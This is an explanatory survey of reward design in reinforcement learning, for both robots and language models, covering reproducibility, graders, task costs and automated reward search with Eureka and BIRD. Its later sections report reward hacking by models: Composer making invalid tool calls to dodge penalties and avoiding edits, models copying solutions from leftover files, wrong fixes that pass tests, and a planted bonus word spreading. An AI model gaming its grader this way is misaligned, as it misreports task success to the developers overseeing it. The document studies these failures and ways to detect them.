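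The designer tries all ten rewards with A and keeps the best. The best of ten is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so A succeeds about 85 per cent of the time. B, trained with the same reward, succeeds about 70 per cent of the time. The paper reports a 15-point advantage for A, but it would have reported an advantage for B if the designer had tuned the reward with B instead.

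More seeds would not correct this, because A does succeed 85 per cent of the time with the chosen reward. Extra runs only make the misleading gap look more certain. The gap is smaller if the two algorithms tend to do well with the same rewards, falling to about 7.5 points with a correlation of 0.5. But Booth and colleagues found almost no agreement between algorithms in their toy task, so the example may not be far-fetched.

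The same bias affects *ablations*, experiments that remove one component of a method to measure its contribution. Suppose a method succeeds 90 per cent of the time with a new component and 65 per cent without it, but retuning the reward for the simpler version would raise its success rate to 85 per cent. The ablation would then show a 25-point gain from a component that adds only 5 points.

*FastTD3* reports that, with a reward others had tuned for PPO, a humanoid robot walked naturally when trained with PPO but made abrupt arm movements when trained with FastTD3. Stronger penalties suited FastTD3 better, but with them PPO learned slowly and produced a robot that walked too slowly to be useful. Comparing the algorithms with either reward alone would have been unfair to one of them. It is fairer to tune the reward separately for each algorithm, with the same number of trials, and then compare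 them on the task metric, but this doubles the work.

### Seeds, code and too few runs

Researchers have documented several other causes of unreliable results more thoroughly than they have documented rewards. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah ten times with TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and compared the groups' averages. A statistical test gave p = 0.0016, so the difference could have been mistaken for one between two algorithms. This single case doesn't show how often such splits occur, but *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that every deep reinforcement learning paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer.

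Henderson and colleagues also ran three published versions of TRPO with the same settings. On HalfCheetah, the average returns were 1,939, 834 and 205. Reward scale also affected the results, although it does not change which policy is best. DDPG, an off-policy method, failed to learn HalfCheetah when the researchers multiplied every reward by less than 0.01.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found nine details in OpenAI's standard PPO program that the original PPO paper described barely or not at all. Two of them change the reward. The program divides each reward by a running measure of how much returns vary, and it clips rewards to a range such as −10 to 10. The researchers trained both algorithms with and without such details and obtained these average returns:

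| Simulated robot | TRPO without details | TRPO with details | PPO without details | PPO with details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 586 | 1,030 | 674 | 806 |
| Walker2d | 2,791 | 3,050 | 2,735 | 3,292 |
| Hopper | 2,043 | 2,466 | 2,142 | 2,513 |

Researchers usually compared PPO with certain implementation details to TRPO without them. On Humanoid, this makes PPO look 38 per cent better. When both have the details, TRPO is 28 per cent better, although this may overstate its advantage because Engstrom and colleagues gave TRPO one extra detail and searched more of its settings. They also switched four of the details on and off separately, and three of them, including reward scaling, made a significant difference. Part of PPO's apparent advantage therefore came from a change to the reward that most readers would not have known about.

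Agarwal and colleagues studied the effect of using too few runs by training five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, allowing two to three hours of play per game. They then drew small sets of runs at random to imitate what a typical paper would report. Most papers on this benchmark had used three or five runs, but it took 50 to 100 to estimate the median score reliably. The scoring rule could also determine which algorithm appeared better. The published result for an algorithm called CURL used the best score reached during training rather than the final score. When Agarwal and colleagues scored a competitor, DER, the same way, it did far better than CURL's published result.

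Some of these lessons have since become standard teaching. In the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), students learn that the implementation is part of the algorithm. But results still vary between runs. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained PPO and SAC 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks. About 30 per cent of the PPO runs failed on one of these tasks, swinging up a pendulum.

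The spread is the gap between the 5th- and 95th-percentile runs, as a share of the possible range of returns. On 21 tasks that PPO, SAC and two model-based methods could all learn to some extent, the average gap was 29 per cent for PPO, 20 per cent for SAC, 18 per cent for TD-MPC2 and 12 per cent for the older TD-MPC. In the same study's supervised-learning experiments, the gap never exceeded 5 per cent.

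Reporting also remains uneven. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asks authors whether their paper gives all the information needed to reproduce its main results, but it does not require them to release code. *DyJR* (2026), which presents a training method for language models, answered "No". The paper supplies the main settings, and its answer at least alerts other researchers that they would need further parameters and records to repeat some additional analyses exactly.

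### Claimed gains in language-model reasoning

Test results for language models have a further source of error, because developers often use very few questions. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested published models on the same software and hardware. One of the main benchmarks, the 2024 AIME, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises a model's score by 3.3 percentage points. When the researchers retested the same trained model and changed only the random seed, the scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. Moving a model to a different computing cluster changed its score by up to 8 points.

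Several claimed improvements disappeared when Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the models. The OpenRS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 per cent from reinforcement learning, but in the retest their three models scored between 29 and 31 per cent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 29 per cent for the model they were trained from. Of the models trained from that starting point, only DeepScaleR improved robustly across benchmarks.

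This verdict may be slightly harsh. The model STILL-3 scored 35 per cent on the same test, and based on the published averages and spreads, its six-point gain would be statistically significant in an ordinary t-test. But with so many models and benchmarks, a few differences will appear significant by chance.

Reinforcement learning did better when it started from models without earlier training in long reasoning. In a version called Oat-Zero, it raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 64 to 79 per cent, a gain far too large to be noise. But gains did not always carry over to newer questions. Oat-Zero's training raised the score on the 2024 AIME from 21 to 28 per cent, while the score on the 2025 AIME stayed at about 9. Hochlehnert and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting to the older test.

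Later work mostly supports the view that reinforcement learning can bring large gains, while the differences between its variants are often small. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes the gains as substantial, though it is still unclear whether training adds new abilities or brings out existing ones. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared several variants of GRPO, a standard method that scores each answer against the others in its group. In a one-billion-parameter model trained for 80 steps, the variants differed no more than runs with different random seeds did.

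*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) shows why extra seeds can be worth their cost. It proposes a variant of GRPO and tests it on AIME problems. With the main seed, the variant solved 8.6 per cent of the problems on the first attempt, against 7.6 per cent for ordinary GRPO. With two other seeds, it did slightly worse than GRPO, by 0.1 and 0.5 percentage points. When the models had 256 attempts at each problem, the variant solved more than GRPO with all three seeds, by 2.3 to 4.4 points. The main seed alone would not have revealed that the first-attempt advantage was less consistent than the advantage at 256 attempts.

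### How much of the problem comes from rewards

Much of this unreliability arises without any change in the reward. Tanaka and Mahmood used the same reward in all 100 runs of a task, so differences between rewards cannot explain the spread, though a different reward might have made the runs more consistent. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested finished models, so the training reward cannot explain why the same model's score moved by several points. The reward does contribute in other cases, such as the hidden reward scaling in PPO, but its effects there are mixed with those of other implementation details.

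*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) allows a more direct comparison. It reports nine training runs of a small model that answers questions by searching, with three seeds for each of three rewards. The first reward required an exact match with the correct answer, the second gave partial credit for overlapping words, and the third combined partial credit with a term for correct formatting. The table gives the average share of exactly correct answers, which was 9.2 per cent before training.

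| Reward | Best result within 180 steps | With longer training for two of the seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit and format | 30.7% | 31.5% |
| Partial credit | 30.5% | 31.8% |
| Exact match | 27.1% | 29.4% |

Within 180 steps, the exact-match reward was worst for every seed, and the choice of reward accounts for about 48 per cent of the variation among the nine scores. With longer training, the share due to reward choice falls to about 22 per cent. If the three rewards were equally good, chance would produce an average share of 25 per cent in an experiment of this size, so the longer runs provide no evidence that the choice mattered. The shorter runs suggest that the exact-match reward may simply be slower.

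*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) compared a reward for correct reasoning with deliberately useless rewards, keeping the data, model, optimiser and training budget the same. Random rewards lowered the average score on other benchmarks by 1.3 points, and rewards for format alone left it unchanged. Only the reward for correct reasoning raised it, so the reward was responsible for essentially all of the gain in this experiment.

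The effect of reward design on results varies too much for a single percentage to describe it. A reward that measures the wrong thing can ruin a result, but two sensible rewards may produce results that differ no more than those from two random seeds. The reward probably matters most on new robots and new tasks, where researchers have no shared benchmark and each team writes its own reward.

### How run length limits the number of decisions

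Training time also affects how quickly a project can move. If each design decision depends on the result of the previous run, the number of decisions in a year of 8,760 hours is

decisions per year = 8,760 / (hours per run + hours to inspect the result and decide)

| Length of one run | Decisions a year, if inspection takes no time | Decisions a year, with one hour of inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 36 | 36 |
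| 14 hours | 626 | 584 |
| 4 hours | 2,190 | 1,752 |
| 15 minutes | 35,040 | 7,008 |

The designer's speed makes almost no difference when a run takes ten days, but the designer becomes the bottleneck when a run takes 15 minutes, as it did when Seo and colleagues trained humanoids to walk. The table assumes that someone is available day and night. A person who works 1,800 hours a year and spends an hour on each result could make about 1,440 decisions with 15-minute runs.

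Developers can wait less by training several candidates at once, but the returns diminish. Suppose a designer wants the largest effort penalty that does not make a robot stand still, and each run shows whether one value is too high. Testing one value at a time halves the remaining range with each run, so three runs narrow it to an eighth. Seven simultaneous runs at evenly spaced values narrow it as much in the time of one run. Replacing ten successive runs this way would take 1,023 simultaneous ones.

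Parallel runs help less when the next idea depends on unexpected behaviour in an earlier run. Randløv and Alstrøm had to see their simulated bicycle going in circles before they knew that the reward needed a penalty for riding away from the goal. Different seeds are easier to run in parallel because no seed depends on another's result.

Shorter experiments can also replace long ones. Khatri and colleagues predicted the outcome of a run halfway through it, and a developer who trusted such a prediction could decide in half the time. Experiments on small models finish even sooner, but the best settings for a small model may not suit a large one.

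Researchers can reuse each other's work. *FastTD3* copied the robot configuration and reward functions of an existing project, Booster Gym, into the simulator it used. Reusing a reward can save a team most of the search for one, but it also carries over any bias towards the algorithm for which the original designers tuned it.

These replies make it hard to show that reward design slows the field as a whole. It does slow projects with long runs, unexpected failures and no existing reward to copy. Henderson and colleagues warned that unpublished details would waste effort and slow progress. That seems right, but nobody has measured how much faster the field would have moved without these problems.

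### The cost of experiments

Company accounts give a rough idea of how much computing goes into experiments. In the Epoch AI article *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate what share of three developers' spending on research computing went to the final training of released models.

| Developer | Spending on research computing | Share for final training runs |
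|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

The OpenAI figures are for 2024, and those for the two Chinese companies cover 12-month periods ending in 2025. The rest of the money paid for experiments of all sizes, synthetic training data, basic research and models that the companies never released. Reward tuning is an unknown and possibly small part of this spending, so the figures don't show how much it costs.

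The estimates are also rough. If Denain and Wu leave out MiniMax's Hailuo models, whose training cost is especially uncertain, the company's share falls to about 12 per cent, which they consider a lower bound. They also assume different processor efficiencies for reinforcement learning in different places, 5 to 20 per cent of peak speed in the main text and 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix. The lower range would make the same amount of reinforcement learning at least twice as expensive.

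If most of the money goes into finding out what works, a competitor who already knows can avoid much of the expense. At OpenAI's ratio, a company that learned every useful result could save up to 90 per cent. This is a rough upper limit on the value of what a developer learns from its experiments, including its staff's unwritten knowledge. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with followers needing fewer experiments, but Z.ai's is not, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

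Smaller groups can't repeat the leading developers' experiments to check their results. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. Even academic benchmarks can be expensive. Agarwal and colleagues cite more than 1,000 GPU-days for five runs on each of about 50 Atari games under the standard rules, which would cost over $72,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. Khatri and colleagues used 16,000 GPU-hours for each of their ablation tests. At that scale, comparing two versions of a method with five seeds each would take 160,000 GPU-hours and cost $480,000 at the same price.

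Careful work on small models is much cheaper. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), a study of how well models keep their reasoning skills during later training, registered every experiment and its predictions in advance, reported the outcome of each prediction, and released its code and results. An independent audit recomputed the main results from the raw files. The reported runs cost about $2,437 in computing. At $3 per GPU-hour, that would buy about 800 GPU-hours, or 5 per cent of one test by Khatri and colleagues.

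## Graders and environments as reward functions for language models

A walking robot's reward function adds up a dozen or more measurements at every step, but a language model often receives a single score for a whole rollout, from a program called a *grader*. For a mathematics problem, the grader compares the final answer with the correct one. For a programming task, it runs *unit tests*, short programs that each check one piece of behaviour. When no program can check the result, as with a business report, developers can write a list of criteria, called a *rubric*, and have a second language model decide which ones the answer meets. Developers may also subtract points for long answers or poor style.

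A reward is *verifiable* if an automatic check can compute it. Andrej Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review* describes such rewards as "objective (non-gameable)" and credits them with making much longer training runs possible. If that is right, developers should have little reward design left to do, because the reward is the task metric itself and there are no weights to balance.

Developers who do combine several scores don't have to add them. For some programming tasks, Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) multiplies them:

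R = R_test × S_solution × S_behaviour

The reward is the product of three scores. R_test is 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 otherwise. A model provides the other two, one for the quality of the code and one for how the agent went about the work. Code that passes with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 earns 0.72, while code that fails earns 0 whatever its other scores. A weighted sum would give points for tidy code that doesn't work, much as a robot arm can collect points for hovering near a button without pressing it.

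### One coding task

In one task in Xiaomi's report, the model must correct a misleading error message in Astropy, a Python library for astronomers. The message appears when a program removes a column that a time series requires.

Developers often build such tasks from a fix that a project's programmers have already made. According to Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL*, which covers about 365,000 tasks from 23 collections, a task usually includes a description of the problem, a copy of the code from just before the fix, the fix as a reference solution, and tests that distinguish the two versions.

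At the start of a rollout, the training system loads the old code, without the tests, into a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment. The model reads the description, edits files and runs commands. When it finishes, the grader adds the tests and runs them. Some of these tests failed on the old code, and others passed. The score is 1 if they all pass now and 0 otherwise.

Somebody has to decide what the tests check, so this is less objective than it looks. If a test requires the exact wording that Astropy's programmers chose for the new message, a model that writes an equally clear message in different words scores zero. Prime Intellect warns that tests from real projects often depend on details like this. A looser test might accept any message, including another misleading one.

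The developer also decides what the sandbox contains. If it includes the project's later history or an open internet connection, the model can look up the published fix and copy it. Blocking all internet access prevents some of this copying, but can also stop the model from installing software it needs.

Two checks catch many bad tasks. The grader must give 0 to the unchanged code and 1 to the code with the reference solution applied. In two task collections, Multi-SWE and Scale-SWE, 2,232 of 4,703 tasks and 17,202 of 20,181 tasks passed Prime Intellect's checks, respectively. Xiaomi also repeats the tests eight times to find any that pass or fail at random. But the reference solution can pass a test that rejects other correct solutions, so these checks can't reveal that problem.

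### How often tests reward the wrong work

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured the opposite error, where tests accept a wrong solution. Rajan asked language models to write wrong fixes that would pass the tests for 49 tasks from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22 per cent of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 58 per cent.

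"Wrong" here means the code behaved differently from the reference solution on at least one input, and some of those differences may be harmless. The task description mentions the kind of case where the code differed in only 8 per cent of the tasks for the older model and 22 per cent for the newer one.

A model in training may not search for loopholes as hard as one instructed to find them. Rajan therefore also examined 873 test-passing solutions that other researchers had used to train a coding model. A reviewing model was shown how these solutions and the reference solutions behaved on test inputs, and it labelled 6.9 per cent of the 873 as wrong. No person checked the labels, and a second model labelled a larger share as wrong.

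Correcting the tests takes a lot of work. Rajan reports that the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks, about 50 minutes each. Rajan's method still found wrong solutions that passed the tests for 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired version.

It is less clear how much harm these errors do. Rajan cites a preregistered experiment that compared training with and without leaky tests on short Python exercises. Results on new problems differed by only 0.2 percentage points. Longer tasks may offer more ways to earn an undeserved reward, so the harm there could be greater.

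A grader can also judge every test case correctly and still give a misleading total. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model on 147 environments, one of which required it to write graphics software. In one group of tests, 93 per cent of the visible cases expected the software to report a failure. Software that always reported a failure therefore got most of those cases right. For tasks that ask a program to tell valid inputs from invalid ones, the researchers switched to a score called Youden's J:

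J = share of valid inputs accepted + share of invalid inputs rejected − 1

A program that rejects everything now scores 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, one that guesses also scores 0 on average, and a perfect program scores 1. Choosing this scoring rule is ordinary reward design, even though every individual check is objective. Karpathy's description fits a mathematics problem with a single numerical answer much better than it fits a programming task.

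### What a task costs

For an article published with Epoch AI in early 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at leading AI developers, smaller laboratories and companies that sell training environments. Several agreed that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A few very complex programming tasks cost about $20,000.

The environment can add to this cost. One interviewee mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a faithful replica of a product like Slack, the workplace chat program. If the replica supports 300 tasks, it adds $1,000 to the cost of each. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five.

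The interviewees most often named resistance to reward hacking as the main sign of a good task. A founder of one environment company said it takes "many many iterations" to check a grader for reward hacking. The model also has to be able to solve the task some of the time, and several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3 per cent, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If no attempt succeeds, the task may be impossible, so a person has to check by trying to solve it without seeing the answer.

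The main bottleneck was quality control. Interviewees said that finding experts was easier than managing them, checking their work and making sure they didn't have a language model write the tasks. Many of the interviewees sell or buy tasks, so they may have reasons to stress how hard the work is, but the faults that Rajan and Prime Intellect found support their account.

Barber and Denain compare the price of a task with an estimate that training uses about $2,400 in compute per task. It comes from Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, an article by the company Mechanize, which sells such tasks. Their calculation is

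500,000 tokens × 64 attempts × $15 per million tokens × 5 runs = $2,400

The 500,000 tokens were a forecast, based on Mechanize having seen about 100,000 tokens per attempt and assuming that this would grow fivefold in a year. The price is what xAI charged customers for text from Grok 4, on the reasoning that xAI could have sold the same computing time. That may overstate the cost if the developer has processors it could not otherwise have rented out. The five runs are an assumption about how often a developer reuses a task in research and production.

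Because the calculation multiplies everything together, modest changes have a large effect. The table keeps the price at $15 per million tokens.

| Tokens per attempt | Attempts per group | Runs | Compute per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 64 | 5 | $2,400 |
| 100,000 | 64 | 5 | $480 |
| 500,000 | 16 | 5 | $600 |
| 500,000 | 64 | 1 | $480 |
| 130,000 | 16 | 1 | $31 |

The last row is close to what Xiaomi did in October 2026 with its larger model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro. The company spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning over at least 30 steps of 1,568 tasks each. Each use of a task therefore cost at most about $55, including the updates and grading that Mechanize leaves out, and five uses would cost at most about $275. The leading developers may well spend more, since they probably train larger models on longer tasks.

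Mechanize concludes that developers should soon pay a few thousand dollars per task and prefer tasks that experts build by hand. Mechanize sells this kind of work, and its article ends with a job advertisement for engineers to do it. The argument has some force, because a faulty task wastes more money when each attempt costs more. But the right price depends on how much each extra dollar improves a task, and Mechanize gives no measurements of that. Automatic checks that reject bad tasks might prevent the wasted compute for less money. Mechanize also predicted that developers would move away from generated tasks, but Cursor and Xiaomi have both used large numbers of them.

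### The rewards behind Composer

Cursor's Composer models are programming assistants, so the company wants them to do more than pass tests. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the reward depends on whether the code is correct, succinct and consistent with good engineering practice. Other reward terms cover coding style and communication, and penalise poor tool use, such as writing a to-do list and not finishing the items.

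Another term penalises effort:

C(x) = [(1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1] / [k(1 − q)]

Here x is a weighted sum of six quantities, including the number of tokens the model uses for thinking and the number of times it calls a tool. The hyperparameters k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for example, the first three units of effort add 2 points to the penalty, but three more units after the 99th add only 0.3. The penalty therefore strongly encourages quick answers to easy requests while still allowing long work on hard ones. Cursor has to choose the six weights as well as k and q, so some of the tuning familiar from robotics remains.

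The training algorithm can also magnify the effect of style terms. GRPO usually divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Suppose every answer in a group is correct, but half score 1.00 and half score 0.99 because of style. After the division, they count as +1 and −1, the same as if half the answers had been right and half wrong. Cursor left out the division to avoid this.

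Other problems appeared only during training. Composer 2 started writing long passages of reasoning in code comments and at times stopped using any tool except the terminal. Cursor watched for such behaviors and added rewards to discourage them.

For Composer 2.5, Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks. In one type, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model must rebuild the feature so that the original tests pass. As the model improved, it sometimes found leftover files that let it reconstruct the deleted code instead of working out a solution. Cursor used monitoring agents to find and diagnose these cases. Xiaomi tries to prevent the same problem by deleting build logs, compiled files and caches that could reveal a solution.

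Cursor also trains Composer on the reactions of real users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe two flaws in that reward in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which the model called a tool incorrectly. Suppose a success counts as +1 and a failure as −1. A task with a 30 per cent chance of success then has an average reward of −0.4, while a discarded example counts as 0. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor corrected this by counting invalid calls as failures.

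The other flaw came from basing part of the reward on the model's edits. Composer could avoid the penalty for a bad edit by asking the user a question instead, and it began to edit less and less. Cursor noticed the decline and changed the reward.

In a live comparison with Composer 1.5, training on users' reactions raised the share of edits that stayed in the code by 2.3 per cent and cut dissatisfied replies by 3.1 per cent. These gains are modest, but they were measured while people did their own work, and a model could not easily produce them by exploiting a loophole in a grader.

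### When reward hacking appears

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) shows that researchers can study reward hacking cheaply. Its experiments used a model with a billion parameters, and one demonstration took 30 minutes and cost $0.64. The model wrote short texts that had to follow rules, such as using exactly five sentences. The reward also included a hidden bonus for the word "silver", which the instructions never mentioned:

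reward = (1 − w) × score for following the rules + w × hidden bonus

The researchers kept the instructions the same and changed how the visible part of the reward scored the rules.

| How the rules counted | Score for the rules | Steps until the hidden bonus reached half its maximum |
|---|---|---|
| All had to be met | Stayed near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest counted | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one was enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
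| Average of all rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The word "silver" spread fastest when the model could not improve its score for the rules, because they were either too hard or already satisfied. Adding a rule against the letter "v", which should have excluded "silver", sped up the hacking. The rule made a good score harder to reach, so the bonus became the easier way to gain reward. An instruction not to write about metals had a similar effect, perhaps because it drew the model's attention to related words.

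In another experiment, the model wrote stories about a forest, and the researchers rewarded different words in separate runs. A word that appeared in 7.8 per cent of stories before training reached half of them after 11 steps, while one that started at 0.3 per cent took 45 steps. A word that started at 0.16 per cent had reached 48 per cent by the end of the 100 steps. Rare behaviour therefore still spread, but more slowly. Prime Intellect gives one figure per setting, so small differences, such as 47 steps versus 51, may be due to chance.

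A planted bonus is simpler than an accidental flaw. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained models on mathematics problems with another model as the only grader. Such graders sometimes accept an answer that contains no solution. To predict which of these empty answers would spread first, the researchers calculated its *exposure*:

exposure = answers per step × share containing the pattern × share of those accepted

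With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 2 per cent of them and passes 60 per cent of the time has an exposure of 3.1. One that appears in 0.5 per cent and passes 90 per cent of the time has an exposure of 1.2. The first should spread sooner, although the grader is worse at rejecting the second. In the 12 main runs where hacking occurred, the pattern with the highest exposure always spread first, while the pattern with the highest pass rate spread first in only six.

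Lyu and colleagues found hacking only on hard problems, whereas Prime Intellect also found it on easy ones, probably because the rewards differed. Prime Intellect's bonus was still available after the model had followed every rule. In Lyu and colleagues' study, an empty answer earned no more than a correct one, so a model that could already solve the problem had little to gain from submitting an empty one.

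Lyu and colleagues also had to fine-tune the model beforehand to produce the patterns. The original model produced them in only 19 of 174,760 answers, and control runs without this fine-tuning showed no hacking within 300 steps. A flawed grader can therefore cause no visible trouble in a short run, though a more capable model, or the same model in a longer run, may still exploit the flaw.

### Models that build and audit tasks

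By late 2026, developers were using language models to do much of the building and checking of tasks. Xiaomi's agents write task descriptions, tests and rubrics. For each programming task, one agent makes four attempts, and another judges whether each attempt is correct. If this judgement differs from the test result, the tests may be too loose or too strict. A "hack agent" then looks for ways to score without doing the task. Xiaomi repaired the environments and reran this agent until it found no more.

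During training, another model compares the attempts at many of the programming tasks and sets the reward to zero for any confirmed hack. Grading took 12.7 per cent of the cost of training the larger model. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2 per cent of attempts, but this figure excludes any the grader missed. In a smaller trial without the grader's comparison, rollouts were much longer, and the model increasingly added workarounds that might help it pass the tests but made the code harder to maintain.

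Rajan's results show why a model shouldn't make the final decision when a program can. Of the tests that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to repair faulty tasks, 62 per cent failed on the correct solution. When a model judged whether the remaining tests blocked a wrong solution, 38 per cent of the positive verdicts that Rajan could check were mistaken. Newer models may do better, but running each test on both the correct and the wrong solution avoids relying on their judgement. With that check, Rajan's method produced valid tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes.

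Other developers use similar safeguards. *AREX-2* (2026) has a model turn code repositories into tasks and requires the original solution to run and receive a score. *AutoGym* (2026) warns that a model writing tasks in a single pass struggles to control their difficulty and verify the results. Because web design is harder to check by running code, *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calibrates its graders against experts and suspends an environment if the model's scores drift from a separate check.

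Zarov and colleagues merged 305 fixes into 114 environment repositories during training. In 60 of these, the environment had revealed part of the answer, and in 34 it had graded work wrongly or contained a broken task. Only 11 needed changes to the reward design, for example because the reward grew with the number of tool calls. Tuning reward weights was a small part of the work compared with making sure that a high score meant the model had done the task. The researchers checked between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions every one to three days, because many faults appeared only once the model had started to exploit them.

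## Automated reward design with language models

A language model can write both tasks and reward functions. It writes reward code from a description of the task, a program trains a policy with that code, and the model revises the code based on the results. The model therefore does most of the designer's work in the design loop, but each new version of the reward still needs its own training run.

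### From exhaustive search to Eureka

Researchers automated parts of this loop long before language models could write code. Singh and colleagues tried all 3,240 rewards on a fixed list. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes two directions in later work. Some researchers evolved small reward programs, which could take many forms but needed many evaluations. Others tuned the weights of terms that a person had chosen, so their searches could not find a missing term.

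A language model has a better starting point, because it has learned from large amounts of code and can often guess which quantities matter for a task. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, combined GPT-4 with an evolutionary search that works as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads a short description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward. It writes 16 reward functions, each of which also reports the values of its separate terms.
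2. A program trains a policy with PPO for every candidate that runs.
3. The program scores the policies by the task metric and keeps the reward that produced the best one.
4. It lists how the task metric and each reward term changed while that policy trained.
5. GPT-4 reads the winning reward and this list, and writes 16 revised versions for the next round.

A search lasts five rounds by default, so it trains up to 80 policies. Ma and colleagues ran the search five times for every task, training up to 400 policies per task. The list of separate terms helps GPT-4 find out why a reward failed, which can't be determined from the success rate alone. For example, a term that stays flat throughout training is probably too weak or badly scaled.

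In one example, a robot hand has to turn an object. The first reward function, as printed, added the distance between the fingertips and the object, which encouraged the hand to stay away. A revision replaced this with a term that grows as the fingers get closer. Another revision penalized spinning the object too fast. As printed, that penalty is largest just above the speed limit and almost disappears at higher speeds, so even the improved code seems to contain a mistake.

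Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. They report that its rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83 per cent of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52 per cent. The 83 per cent apparently includes ties, since Eureka matched or beat the human rewards on 24 of the 29 tasks (all nine in one collection and 15 of 20 in the other).

The PPO settings had been tuned for the human rewards, which gave those rewards an advantage in the comparison. Eureka also had an advantage, because its search selected rewards by the same metric used to judge the comparison. The human designers may have had far fewer than 400 trained policies to learn from.

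### Eight rewards for one button

Many variants of Eureka have followed, but their developers used different models, tasks and training settings, so the published results are hard to compare. In October 2026, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced BIRD, a benchmark that implements 14 methods as different settings of one program.

In one round of Eureka on the Meta-World button task, the language model wrote eight rewards. All of them passed the automatic checks, but the policies trained with them had very different success rates. PPO trained one policy per reward for a million steps, and the best policy pressed the button in 89 per cent of attempts while the worst never pressed it. With only one policy per reward, part of this difference may be due to the seed.

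The researchers then compared six of the methods on 21 simulated tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards, and every method used the same learning algorithm on each task. Five methods trained 40 policies per search, in five rounds of eight. The sixth, CARD, generates one reward at a time and trained only four policies per search.

REvolve, which evolves several separate groups of rewards, did best on three of the four groups of tasks. No other method consistently beat the rest. CARD did worse, but by less than expected given that it had a tenth of the training budget. The equal budgets may have disadvantaged methods meant for longer searches, since REvolve normally runs seven rounds of 16 candidates and another method, RF-Agent, 11 rounds.

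To find out which ingredients matter, the researchers switched 30 design choices on one at a time, using nine tasks and five seeds. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the policy from the point in training where it scored highest on its own reward, instead of the final policy
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- ranking rewards by task success
- including the last four turns of the search in the prompt.

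The simulator's source code, a larger population of surviving rewards and general advice on reward engineering brought no clear benefit. Small benefits could have gone unnoticed because there were only nine tasks. With 30 tests at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, about one useless choice would also appear helpful by chance.

The researchers also searched for a better combination, starting from RDA, a method that ranks policies with a vision-language model (a language model that can also interpret images), and trying 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks. The last configuration, ERA-U, raised the average success rate by 21 percentage points over RDA, with a 95 per cent interval of 11 to 32 points. It adds five simple choices to RDA. For example, the model describes the idea behind a reward before writing the code, and a new reward replaces the current one only if it scores higher.

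The researchers made a second version, ERA-S, by changing only how the search ranks candidates. Across all 21 tasks, ERA-S came first and ERA-U second, ahead of every published method. This order did not change when they left out the tasks they had used for development.

The 24 configurations did not improve steadily. Configuration 22 was only 1 point better than RDA, with about 13.5 million training steps per search. The final configuration changed which policy it kept, no longer ended runs early and used 40 million steps, so it is unclear how much of the final improvement came from the better rule. The comparison with RDA was fair because both trained 40 policies.

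### Why later rounds add little

In BIRD, each round of revision tends to bring a smaller improvement than the last. The researchers think this happens because most generated rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights instead of changing the structure.

They checked this with a measure of distance between rewards that ignores potential-based shaping. The distance is 0 for rewards that favour the same policies and about 0.7 for unrelated rewards. On Meta-World, rewards generated by three of the methods were about 0.2 from the *reference reward*, the human-written reward that comes with the task. Five rounds of revision brought them no closer. Among 40 combinations of method and task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose in ten. Rewards closer to the reference reward did not produce better policies.

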